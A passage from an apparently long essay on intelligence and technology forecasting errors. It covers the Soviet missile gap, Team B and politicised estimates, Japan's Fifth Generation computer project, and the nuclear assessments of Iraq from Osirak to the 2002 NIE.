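The military services had a stake in the estimates. The Air Force would operate America's bombers and ICBMs, so a high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened its case for funding. The Army and Navy competed for the same budget and had less to gain from a high estimate. These interests don't show that any service was insincere, and the one with the least to gain could still be wrong. But they were a reason to scrutinise the Air Force's figures more closely, especially because it relied more on Soviet doctrine and behaviour than on sightings of missiles. Election politics then made the gap harder to question. Kennedy campaigned partly on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration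 later had to admit that it had never existed.

Analysts also leaned towards the worst plausible case, as they had in the early 1950s, because they thought it prudent. Garthoff objects that political leaders should have decided whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, and that analysts sometimes made the choice for them by raising their estimates. If analysts saw a 10 per cent chance of 500 Soviet missiles and a 90 per cent chance of fewer than 50, for example, a president might reasonably pay for protection against 500. But a president who heard only "up to 500" could not judge how unlikely that number was, or weigh the cost of protection against the risk.

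### How the missile gap ended

In 1961 the United States obtained enough satellite photographs to settle the question. The agencies reported the results that September in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department also published. They could now recognise Soviet launch sites because they knew that the sites closely resembled installations at the test ranges. They had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty.

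US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for a smaller one. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, later recalled that the estimate was exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The true number was four, but the agencies had estimated only a range.

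The Air Force dissented again and put the Soviet force at about 50 in mid-1961. The previous December it had warned that over a critical two years Moscow might use its advantage to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within two years, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and Khrushchev backed down.

The United States kept building after the correction, adding 1,060 missile launchers and bombers to its long-range nuclear forces between 1963 and 1967 and settling on more than 1,000 ICBMs. One reason is that the September estimate lowered the count of existing Soviet missiles much more than it changed beliefs about Soviet plans. The agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and expected the number to rise from late 1962. The build-up also had purposes that did not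 depend on a gap, such as ensuring that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. As with the Manhattan Project, nobody had made the size of the programme depend on the forecast that had helped to launch it.

### Forecasts that were too low

By the early 1970s many critics of the arms race believed that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected all the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards, and found 51 that he could compare with the actual forces of 1972 or earlier. Most gave a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure nine times.

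On average, the midpoint of the ICBM forecasts was 67 per cent of the true figure. This average understates the forecasters' error, because many of the missiles they were predicting already existed or were under construction. For launchers the Soviets had yet to start, Wohlstetter found that the real increase was about three times the forecast. Estimates of how many launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date were only about 3 per cent too low.

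Analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs, but they had to predict how many more Soviet leaders would decide to build. They assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred would do. In 1964 the agencies agreed, without dissent, that it would not try to match the American total. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed, forecast only 600 to 900 ICBMs for 1970, when the actual number was 1,371. Garthoff finds this underestimate hard to understand, since the United States also said it wanted only deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs.

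Wohlstetter suspected that the embarrassment of the missile gap, a public mistake, had encouraged analysts to overcorrect and underestimate Soviet forces. The missile gap may itself have begun as an overcorrection, because before Sputnik analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did.

Later research supports Wohlstetter about the 1960s. Garthoff, working from the NIEs themselves, found forecasts that were too low in every year from 1963 to 1968. But the 51 forecasts Wohlstetter examined are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be. They came from one department, overlapped in time and relied on the same belief about Soviet aims, so a single mistake could make nearly all of them wrong. They also began just after the missile gap error had been corrected. If he had started in 1955, he would have found large errors in both directions.

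The pattern then reversed again, and every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high. Wohlstetter had refuted the claim that American officials always overestimated. He thought they sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated and sometimes got it right.

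The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s may also be an example of the security dilemma. In the five years from 1968, the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missile launchers and bombers, almost exactly as many as the United States had added in the previous five. This looks like a response to the American build-up that followed the missile gap, but the timing alone can't prove it, since Soviet leaders may have wanted a large force anyway. Wohlstetter rejected the idea of an arms spiral and pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since 1961. But Soviet leaders may still have been responding to the missiles those smaller budgets had bought. His stronger argument was that an overestimate need not lead to more arms. If a threat looks large enough, a government may decide that defending against it is futile, as McNamara argued about a large missile defence system.

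### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s damaged the CIA's reputation, and in the mid-1970s hard-line members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence argued that it was still too complacent. They proposed giving the same secret data to outsiders with a more sceptical view of Soviet aims and asking them to write a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The outsiders, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

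Team B accused the agencies of underestimating Soviet weapons and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Garthoff has compared Team B's claims with what later became known.

| Team B's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235, with a shorter range than Team B thought |
| Two new Soviet ICBMs, the SS-18 and SS-19, were very accurate | They were less accurate than Team B thought |
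| The SS-16 mobile ICBM force might not stay small, and the Soviets might convert SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | The Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| The Soviet Union would field a mobile missile defence system | It did not |
| The needs of the civilian economy would not slow the military build-up | Growth in military spending had just slowed, and stayed low for nine years |
| Within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests by force | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament |

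Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He is not neutral, because he had worked on CIA estimates and later helped negotiate arms control with the Soviet Union, but the numbers of bombers and missiles do not depend on his opinions. Team B's claim about Soviet intentions is harder to judge. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war, but accepts that nobody can know for certain what they hoped for.

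Team B treated missing evidence in the opposite way to the Army in 1960. American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and Team B considered this ominous. It should have been mildly reassuring, because finding such a system would have been evidence of a threat.

From 1977 to 1980, the official estimates also exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, after tests that had gone better than expected. By 1978 they forecast that Soviet ICBMs would be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack by 1980 or 1981. This danger became known as the window of vulnerability. By the mid-1980s the agencies had moved the forecast date to the early 1990s. Even if they had been right about accuracy, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers. A commission under Brent Scowcroft made this point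 in 1983, and an NIE had made it ten years earlier.

The CIA also overestimated the growth of Soviet military spending. It put the increase at 4 to 5 per cent a year since 1976, and officials used the figures to argue for higher American defence budgets. In 1982 the agency's analysts found that the actual rate was about 2 per cent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The CIA told Congress the following year, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, stopped mentioning the subject.

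Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, although it made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet objectives more cautious. Its conclusions had a bigger effect outside the agencies, because someone quickly leaked them to the press. *Breaking the ONE* (Kraus 2022) reports that President Ford's National Security Council also discussed Team B's criticisms in January 1977. Asking outsiders to challenge an official estimate is still a good idea, but everyone on Team B was chosen for leaning the same way, and nobody set up a second group to argue that the estimates were too alarming.

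### Presidents' views and the estimates they received

Another explanation for some of these errors, from the economist Oliver Latham, is that analysts told presidents what they already believed. His 2012 paper, *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, found that hawkish presidents received higher estimates of Soviet nuclear strength, relative to the truth, than dovish ones.

Latham collected about 300 estimates and forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers from secret reports, and subtracted the real numbers as reconstructed after the Cold War. He measured presidents' hawkishness with a standard left–right score, based on the positions they took on votes in Congress, and by comparing the words in their defence speeches with those used by the most liberal and the most conservative tenth of Congress. He used only speeches that presidents gave before they had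 access to secret intelligence, so the estimates could not have influenced what they said.

Estimates were about 60 weapons higher for each weapon type when the president was one standard deviation more hawkish, a typical difference between presidents. The effect was larger for forecasts than for estimates of current forces. Latham expected this because it is harder for a president to tell when an analyst has slanted a forecast. The result also held when he allowed for differences between CIA directors, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because hawkish presidents appointed hawkish directors.

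But the 300 estimates cover only seven presidents, so they are not 300 independent tests. Latham allows for this in his statistics, but seven presidents is still a small sample. The results are also weaker when he measures errors as percentages. The speech-based measure then has no statistically significant effect unless he leaves out Eisenhower, whose presidency saw the largest average overestimate.

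Neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy fits the theory well. The speech-based measure rates Eisenhower as fairly dovish, and he resisted the Gaither panel's alarm, yet his analysts gave him the most inflated figures of all. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, but within a year of his taking office the agencies told him that it did not exist. Both cases suggest that the quality of the evidence mattered more than the president's opinions, at least when the evidence was very poor or very good.

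International tension may also explain part of the pattern. Tense periods could lead voters to choose hawkish presidents and lead analysts to raise their estimates, even if the analysts had no wish to please the president. Latham controlled for tension using the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' measure of how close the world is to nuclear war. His main results still showed a link between hawkish presidents and higher estimates, but in one version of the analysis tension also had a separate effect.

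In SMU's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, Joshua Rovner summarises his finding that leaders are most likely to manipulate intelligence estimates when they have committed themselves strongly to a policy and face substantial opposition at home. He attributes the distortion to leaders who need support in a public argument, whereas Latham attributes it to analysts protecting their careers, even if the president sincerely wants the truth. The reports Latham studied were secret, which fits Latham's explanation better because a president could not easily use them to persuade the public. But the two explanations are compatible, and seven presidents are too few to show how much each motive contributed.

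## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

The shock of Sputnik led Eisenhower to create the agency now called DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe its mission as preventing technological surprise. In October 1981 such a surprise seemed to be coming from an ally, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. Experts in the United States and Britain soon forecast that Japan might take the lead in computing and gain considerable economic power as a result. These forecasts described a race in artificial intelligence four decades before the present claims about China.

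### What Japan set out to build

According to Ray's *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993), MITI wanted machines that would understand speech, imitate human reasoning and explain how they reached their conclusions. Its planners hoped these machines would speed up the writing of software and make office workers more productive.

The designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out who someone's grandparents are without step-by-step instructions. Several rules may apply at each point in a proof, and separate processors can try them at the same time. MITI therefore planned a 1,000-processor prototype that could make 100 million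 to a billion logical inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 for a typical workstation of the time.

Work began in April 1982 at a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with researchers on loan from eight companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Over ten years the government spent 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million. MITI's previous big computer project, on very densely packed chips, had cost more, 72 billion yen in about four years, and IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

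MITI had also expected the companies to match its funding, as they had more than done for the chip project. Instead, they sent only researchers, and the government paid for them. Ray reports that every company except the one building the hardware showed no enthusiasm, probably because the work was risky and had no immediate commercial use. An outsider could have taken this as a warning that the companies best placed to judge the project did not expect to make much money from it.

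MITI's intentions were mixed. After visiting ICOT in 1982, the Israeli computer scientist Shapiro reported that the Japanese wanted to build systems for the main computer applications of the next decade and to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge (quoted in Shapiro 1992). They planned to share their results with researchers abroad, which made a secret lead unlikely.

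### The forecast of Japanese dominance

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American builder of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. The AI historian Nils Nilsson quotes their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, in a chapter reposted as Mediagust's *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019). They feared that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", and thought that losing the country's $88 billion information-processing industry would be "a mortal economic wound". In June 1983 Feigenbaum told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. Creative Computing (1984) published the claim that Japan planned to package and sell knowledge as other nations sold energy or food.

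This forecast assumed that reasoning machines were feasible within about ten years, that Japan would build them first, that customers would prefer them to ordinary computers, and that the resulting lead would last long enough to ruin the American industry. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers well and had good evidence that they were serious, but their seriousness was little evidence that their machines would work.

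Japan's industrial record made the forecast persuasive. With MITI's help, Japanese companies had matched the performance of IBM's mainframe computers at prices 15 to 20 per cent lower, and by 1980 they led the world in making the densest chips. But in those projects they had been catching up with American companies, which had already shown what to aim for. The Fifth Generation project involved basic research with no such guide, and it depended heavily on software, where MITI had a poor record. Ray concludes that Western observers overestimated Japan's joint research schemes in the early 1980s after underestimating them, much as American analysts had swung between overestimating and underestimating Soviet missiles.

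European governments were also alarmed. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that their delegations left the October 1981 conference believing that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. About twenty national programmes followed.

### Programmes that Japan caused, and one that it helped to sell

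Britain's Alvey programme was among the most direct responses to the Fifth Generation project. British officials had been looking for industrial partnerships with Japan, but learned that the Japanese mainly wanted access to British academic work on AI. Donald Michie, one of those academics, reportedly said that this would be like collaborating with a vacuum cleaner. Britain started Alvey instead in 1983. The programme cost £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government, and supported about 200 joint research projects by companies and universities.

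The organisers of Alvey partly misunderstood the Japanese method they meant to adopt. They expected the partners to share a great deal of knowledge, but in most of MITI's projects, rival companies divided up the tasks and kept commercially valuable knowledge to themselves. Alvey's partners had to agree on who would own the results before they received public money, which delayed many projects. The official evaluation, which Ray helped to write, credited Alvey with bringing universities and industry together but called its effect on competitiveness the "major disappointment". British companies lost market share while the programme ran, and foreign owners took over all or part of some major firms.

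American companies responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that the Japanese would exploit American advances and get to market first, and he wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them. Partly because of his warning, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together early in 1982. MCC opened the next year with nineteen member companies, which invested $300 million over eight years. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that MCC would concentrate on the areas Japan had targeted.

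Japan was the main reason for creating MCC, although its members were also worried about Japan's actual success with ordinary chips. MCC could exist only because Congress relaxed the antitrust laws, which had discouraged competitors from doing research together. Its managers at first promised only long-term results, but in the late 1980s they began to aim for some earlier ones too. Ray thinks this flexibility helped MCC survive. It closed in 2000.

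DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had a different origin. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted much more money to exploit recent progress in chips, computer design and AI. His proposal reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its plans. Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation was not a major threat. He thought its main purpose was to translate between Japanese and other languages, and he doubted the technical path the Japanese had chosen. But he saw it as what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting money. They found that Congress worried about Japan more than the Reagan administration or computer scientists did.

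DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan it sent out in October 1983, makes a military case, and its executive summary does not mention Japan. The summary proposes an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles, at a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper had insisted on naming such applications because they would help him sell the programme, while Kahn thought technology was too unpredictable for applications to be named in advance.

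DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the programme by 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that it "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing".

Kahn believed that whichever nation dominated information processing would be able to lead the world in the next century, so he was not simply inventing a danger to raise money. But his reasons for the programme did not depend on ICOT succeeding. He would probably have asked for the money even if MITI had announced nothing, though Congress might then have given him less.

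### How the forecast turned out

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. Its largest machines had 256 processors, about a quarter of the planned 1,000. NEC had arranged for its equipment to appear without the company's logo. A New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" and that the government would give its software to anyone who wanted it, even foreigners. MITI extended the work for a year to pursue the 1,000-processor machine, then for another year so that researchers could rewrite their programs for conventional computers.

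The foreign scientists whom ICOT invited to evaluate the project judged it more favorably. Shapiro thought it had reached its technological goals, and his colleagues particularly praised its parallel programming language and operating system. But Shapiro admitted that ICOT had not shown logic programming to be better than the alternatives, and that no commercial applications were on the way. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call the project a "total failure" so far, though he thought this was the wrong test for basic research.

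These evaluators were not neutral. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project and urge two MITI officials to extend it. Still, their reports help explain how ICOT could meet many of its technical targets while the forecast failed. Bibel thought the public had mistaken a broad vision of machines that handle knowledge for the project's final targets. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecast could come true only if that broad vision was achieved.

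The forecast did not come true in the 1990s. Computers that follow spoken instructions and explain their conclusions arrived about thirty years late, mainly through neural networks, which were outside ICOT's research plan. American companies kept their lead in processors and software. The forecast was more accurate about Japan's industrial strength. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips, but their advance came from manufacturing skill and did not depend on reasoning machines. In 1987 the Pentagon and fourteen American chip makers responded with another consortium, Sematech, to which each side agreed to contribute about $500 million over five years.

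### Why the machines fell short

ICOT's special hardware had to compete with ordinary processors that kept improving. Suppose a specialised machine is designed to run logic programs ten times as fast as the ordinary machines then available, but takes four years to build. If ordinary processors become 50 per cent faster each year, they are about five times as fast by the time it is ready, so it is only twice as fast as they are, and two years later it is slower. Bibel thought specialisation probably did help, but that general-purpose machines had improved enough in the meantime to make up for it. Ordinary processors also had far more customers to pay for the next design. Few people outside ICOT could try its software while it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

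A deeper problem with logic programming was that a computer searching for proofs can only find what follows from the facts and rules people have given it, and people struggle to write down everything they know about the world. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers ten choices, a thousand processors let the computer search only three steps further in the same time. To make parallel programs manageable, ICOT adopted a language in which each process commits to one rule and discards the others. This gave up much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

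By the mid-1980s other approaches looked more promising, including neural networks and different kinds of parallel machine. According to a *Nature* article cited by Ray, MITI could not change course because it had promised the Ministry of Finance a machine with 1,000 processors. For its next ten-year programme, MITI planned to try several approaches before choosing between them.

### What the mistake cost

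Defenders of the project point to the people it trained. In its first ten years, 184 researchers worked at ICOT, all under 35. In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), Tick, who had worked there, describes engineers from rival companies using email, publishing abroad and meeting university researchers, all unusual in Japanese companies at the time. Many of them earned doctorates, and several became professors. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997), Odagiri also found that the project spread knowledge effectively, but doubted that it was a model for others. Treleaven credits the alarm about Japan with creating lasting links between companies and universities in different European countries.

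These benefits are real, but they do not make the forecast any better, and governments could have gained many of them without the forecast. Tick thought companies could have gained the same experience in processor design from a more conventional machine. He also proposed a permanent research institute, which would train people just as well without having to produce advanced products by a deadline.

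The mistake did little harm compared with the other cases. Strategic Computing cost about a thirtieth of what the United States spent over the same ten years on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. Nobody was killed, and Japan remained an ally. Most of the money went into research and training that would have had some value even if MITI had never started its project. If the United States had instead tried to hold Japan back with trade restrictions, it would have damaged relations with an ally unnecessarily, because the Japanese machines were not going to work.

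The project's openness also made the error easy for US officials to discover without secret intelligence. ICOT published its research and welcomed foreign visitors, and in 1987 the US National Science Foundation began paying American scientists, including Tick, to work there.

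## Attacks on suspected nuclear weapons programmes: Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran admitted international inspectors at some times and hid things from them at others, so the governments that feared these countries had to guess at much of what was going on. The forecasts about Japan's computers were easier to check, because anyone who doubted them could visit the laboratory. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964 and chose not to. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

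### What the Osirak reactor could produce

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France did not supply it. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

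A reactor makes plutonium when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons from the chain reaction. The Iraqis could have placed extra uranium in or around the core, removed it later and extracted the plutonium chemically. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of the yield that differ by a factor of eight.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
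|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

Five kilograms is enough only for a very advanced design, so a first Iraqi bomb would probably have taken longer. Some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about method. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core might raise the yield to 10 kilograms a year, but that the IAEA or the French would almost certainly notice it.

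Reiter thinks Iraq could not have hidden plutonium production at the reactor for long. French technicians were always at the site. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used so much extra fuel that France could have noticed and stopped deliveries. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident, because Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and could have found another pretext. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

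Israel's leaders believed they had little time to bomb Iraq's reactor. FAS recounts that the air force had to strike before the first fuel went in, because bombing a working reactor could have endangered people living nearby. This deadline depended on the construction schedule and was little indication of how close Iraq was to a bomb. The heads of Mossad and of military intelligence opposed the raid. General Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, told the pilots that "the alternative is our destruction". On 7 June 1981, eight aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

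### Iraq's secret programme

Three months later Saddam, by then president, brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins.

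Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". She writes that the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists the experience they would need if Iraq ever obtained a reactor better suited to making plutonium. Others date the weapons effort earlier. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, but several people who knew the programme accuse Hamza of exaggerating.

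Defenders of the raid argue that it delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Without Osirak, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was slower and harder. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

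Iraq did not have a bomb in 1991, but Reiter doubts that it would have had one even without the raid, because its scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design. The secret programme was ended by the war and inspections that followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, not by the raid. The former inspector David Albright estimates that without the war and inspections, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and could have made enough for three a year by 1997. If Saddam had waited five years before invading Kuwait, the 1981 raid would probably have a much worse reputation.

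The reactor Israel destroyed would have produced plutonium slowly and under constant observation. Iraq replaced it with a larger programme hidden from inspectors. The main uncertainty is whether Iraq would have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts that good inspections might eventually have pushed Iraq to do so, but thinks the raid probably made it happen sooner.

American intelligence missed most of this. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983), CIA analysts wrote that they could see "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. They recognised that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but they expected any bomb to use plutonium, as American analysts had wrongly expected of China, and thought Iraq would need to buy another reactor. They also predicted that Iraq could not produce enough material for a bomb before the 1990s, which was about right, but for the wrong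 reason.

After the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found two industrial-scale plants designed to enrich uranium with large magnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents it had been hiding, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. Western analysts concluded from the plants and documents that Iraq could hide a great deal, but they gave much less weight to Kamel's claim that the weapons had been destroyed.

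### The October 2002 estimate

By September 2002 the American government was openly arguing for war with Iraq, but the intelligence agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one, and the committee later described the hurried drafting in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. Congress requested the estimate only after the public campaign for war had begun, so the estimate can hardly be what first persuaded the White House.

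The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone. The declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), lists their confidence in each main judgement. The table compares these judgements with the September 2004 report by Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the invasion.

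| Judgement in 2002 | Confidence | What Duelfer's team found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | High | No stockpiles, only a few old chemical munitions |
| Iraq was continuing or expanding its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | High | Mostly wrong, though Iraq was developing missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed |
| The agencies were failing to detect parts of these programmes | High | There was little to detect |
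| Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year of obtaining the material | High | Never tested; Iraq ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and its skills had decayed |
| Iraq had no nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007–09 | Moderate | It had none and was not trying to build one |
| When Saddam would use such weapons, or whether he would give them to al-Qaeda | Low | He had none to use or give away |

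The case for war depended on both what Iraq possessed and what Saddam would do with it. The agencies were most confident about the first and least confident about the second. They also wrote that Iraq seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the moment, because exposure of its involvement would give Washington a stronger reason to go to war.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Every agency agreed that 25,000 centrifuges built from tubes of that size could produce enough uranium for about two bombs a year, but this was only an estimate of what Iraq could do if it managed to build them.

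The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to keep the purchases secret. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Duelfer's team later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

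The Energy Department's dissent rejected the most important piece of evidence, but the department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau found the evidence inadequate and refused to give a date for a bomb, because it would not "project a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening". Even the bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, and it did not dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

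Air Force intelligence disputed another claim, that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, and thought they were more likely to be for reconnaissance. The Air Force had been the most alarmed service during the missile gap. On Iraq, the agencies that knew the equipment best were usually the sceptics, but the Army's rocket specialists wrongly thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

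### What officials told the public

On 26 August 2002, five weeks before the agencies finished the estimate, Vice-President Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Energy Department experts had been disputing that view of the tubes inside the government since 2001.

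In October the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) for the public. The secret estimate began with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public paper omitted "We judge that". Readers learned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts. In *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, a committee of the Australian Parliament later marked all the wording the CIA had left out.

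President Bush said in a speech on 7 October 2002 that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it made, bought or stole enough highly enriched uranium. This was consistent with the intelligence agencies' estimate. But the agencies thought Iraq would probably need until 2007 to 2009 without foreign material, and they could not confirm that it had obtained even uranium ore. Listeners could easily miss the condition attached to the shorter, much more alarming timeline. Congress authorised the use of force that week.

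UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops. In August 2003, while the search for weapons was still under way, the CIA director, George Tenet, wrote "We stand by the judgments in the NIE" (Tenet (2003), in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*).

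### How one mistake led to the other

A commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story and whom American analysts had not been able to question. The case for chemical weapons relied on satellite pictures of suspicious trucks, and activity appeared to increase partly because the satellites were taking more pictures.

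The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure, though it accepted that the atmosphere before the war did not encourage doubt. It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report leaves open whether they misled the public.

The earlier failure was an important cause of this one, because analysts who had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s were determined not to miss another. The 2002 estimate states that analysts lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes, and that what Iraq had hidden before 1991 showed how good it was at concealment. It therefore concludes that they were seeing only part of what existed.

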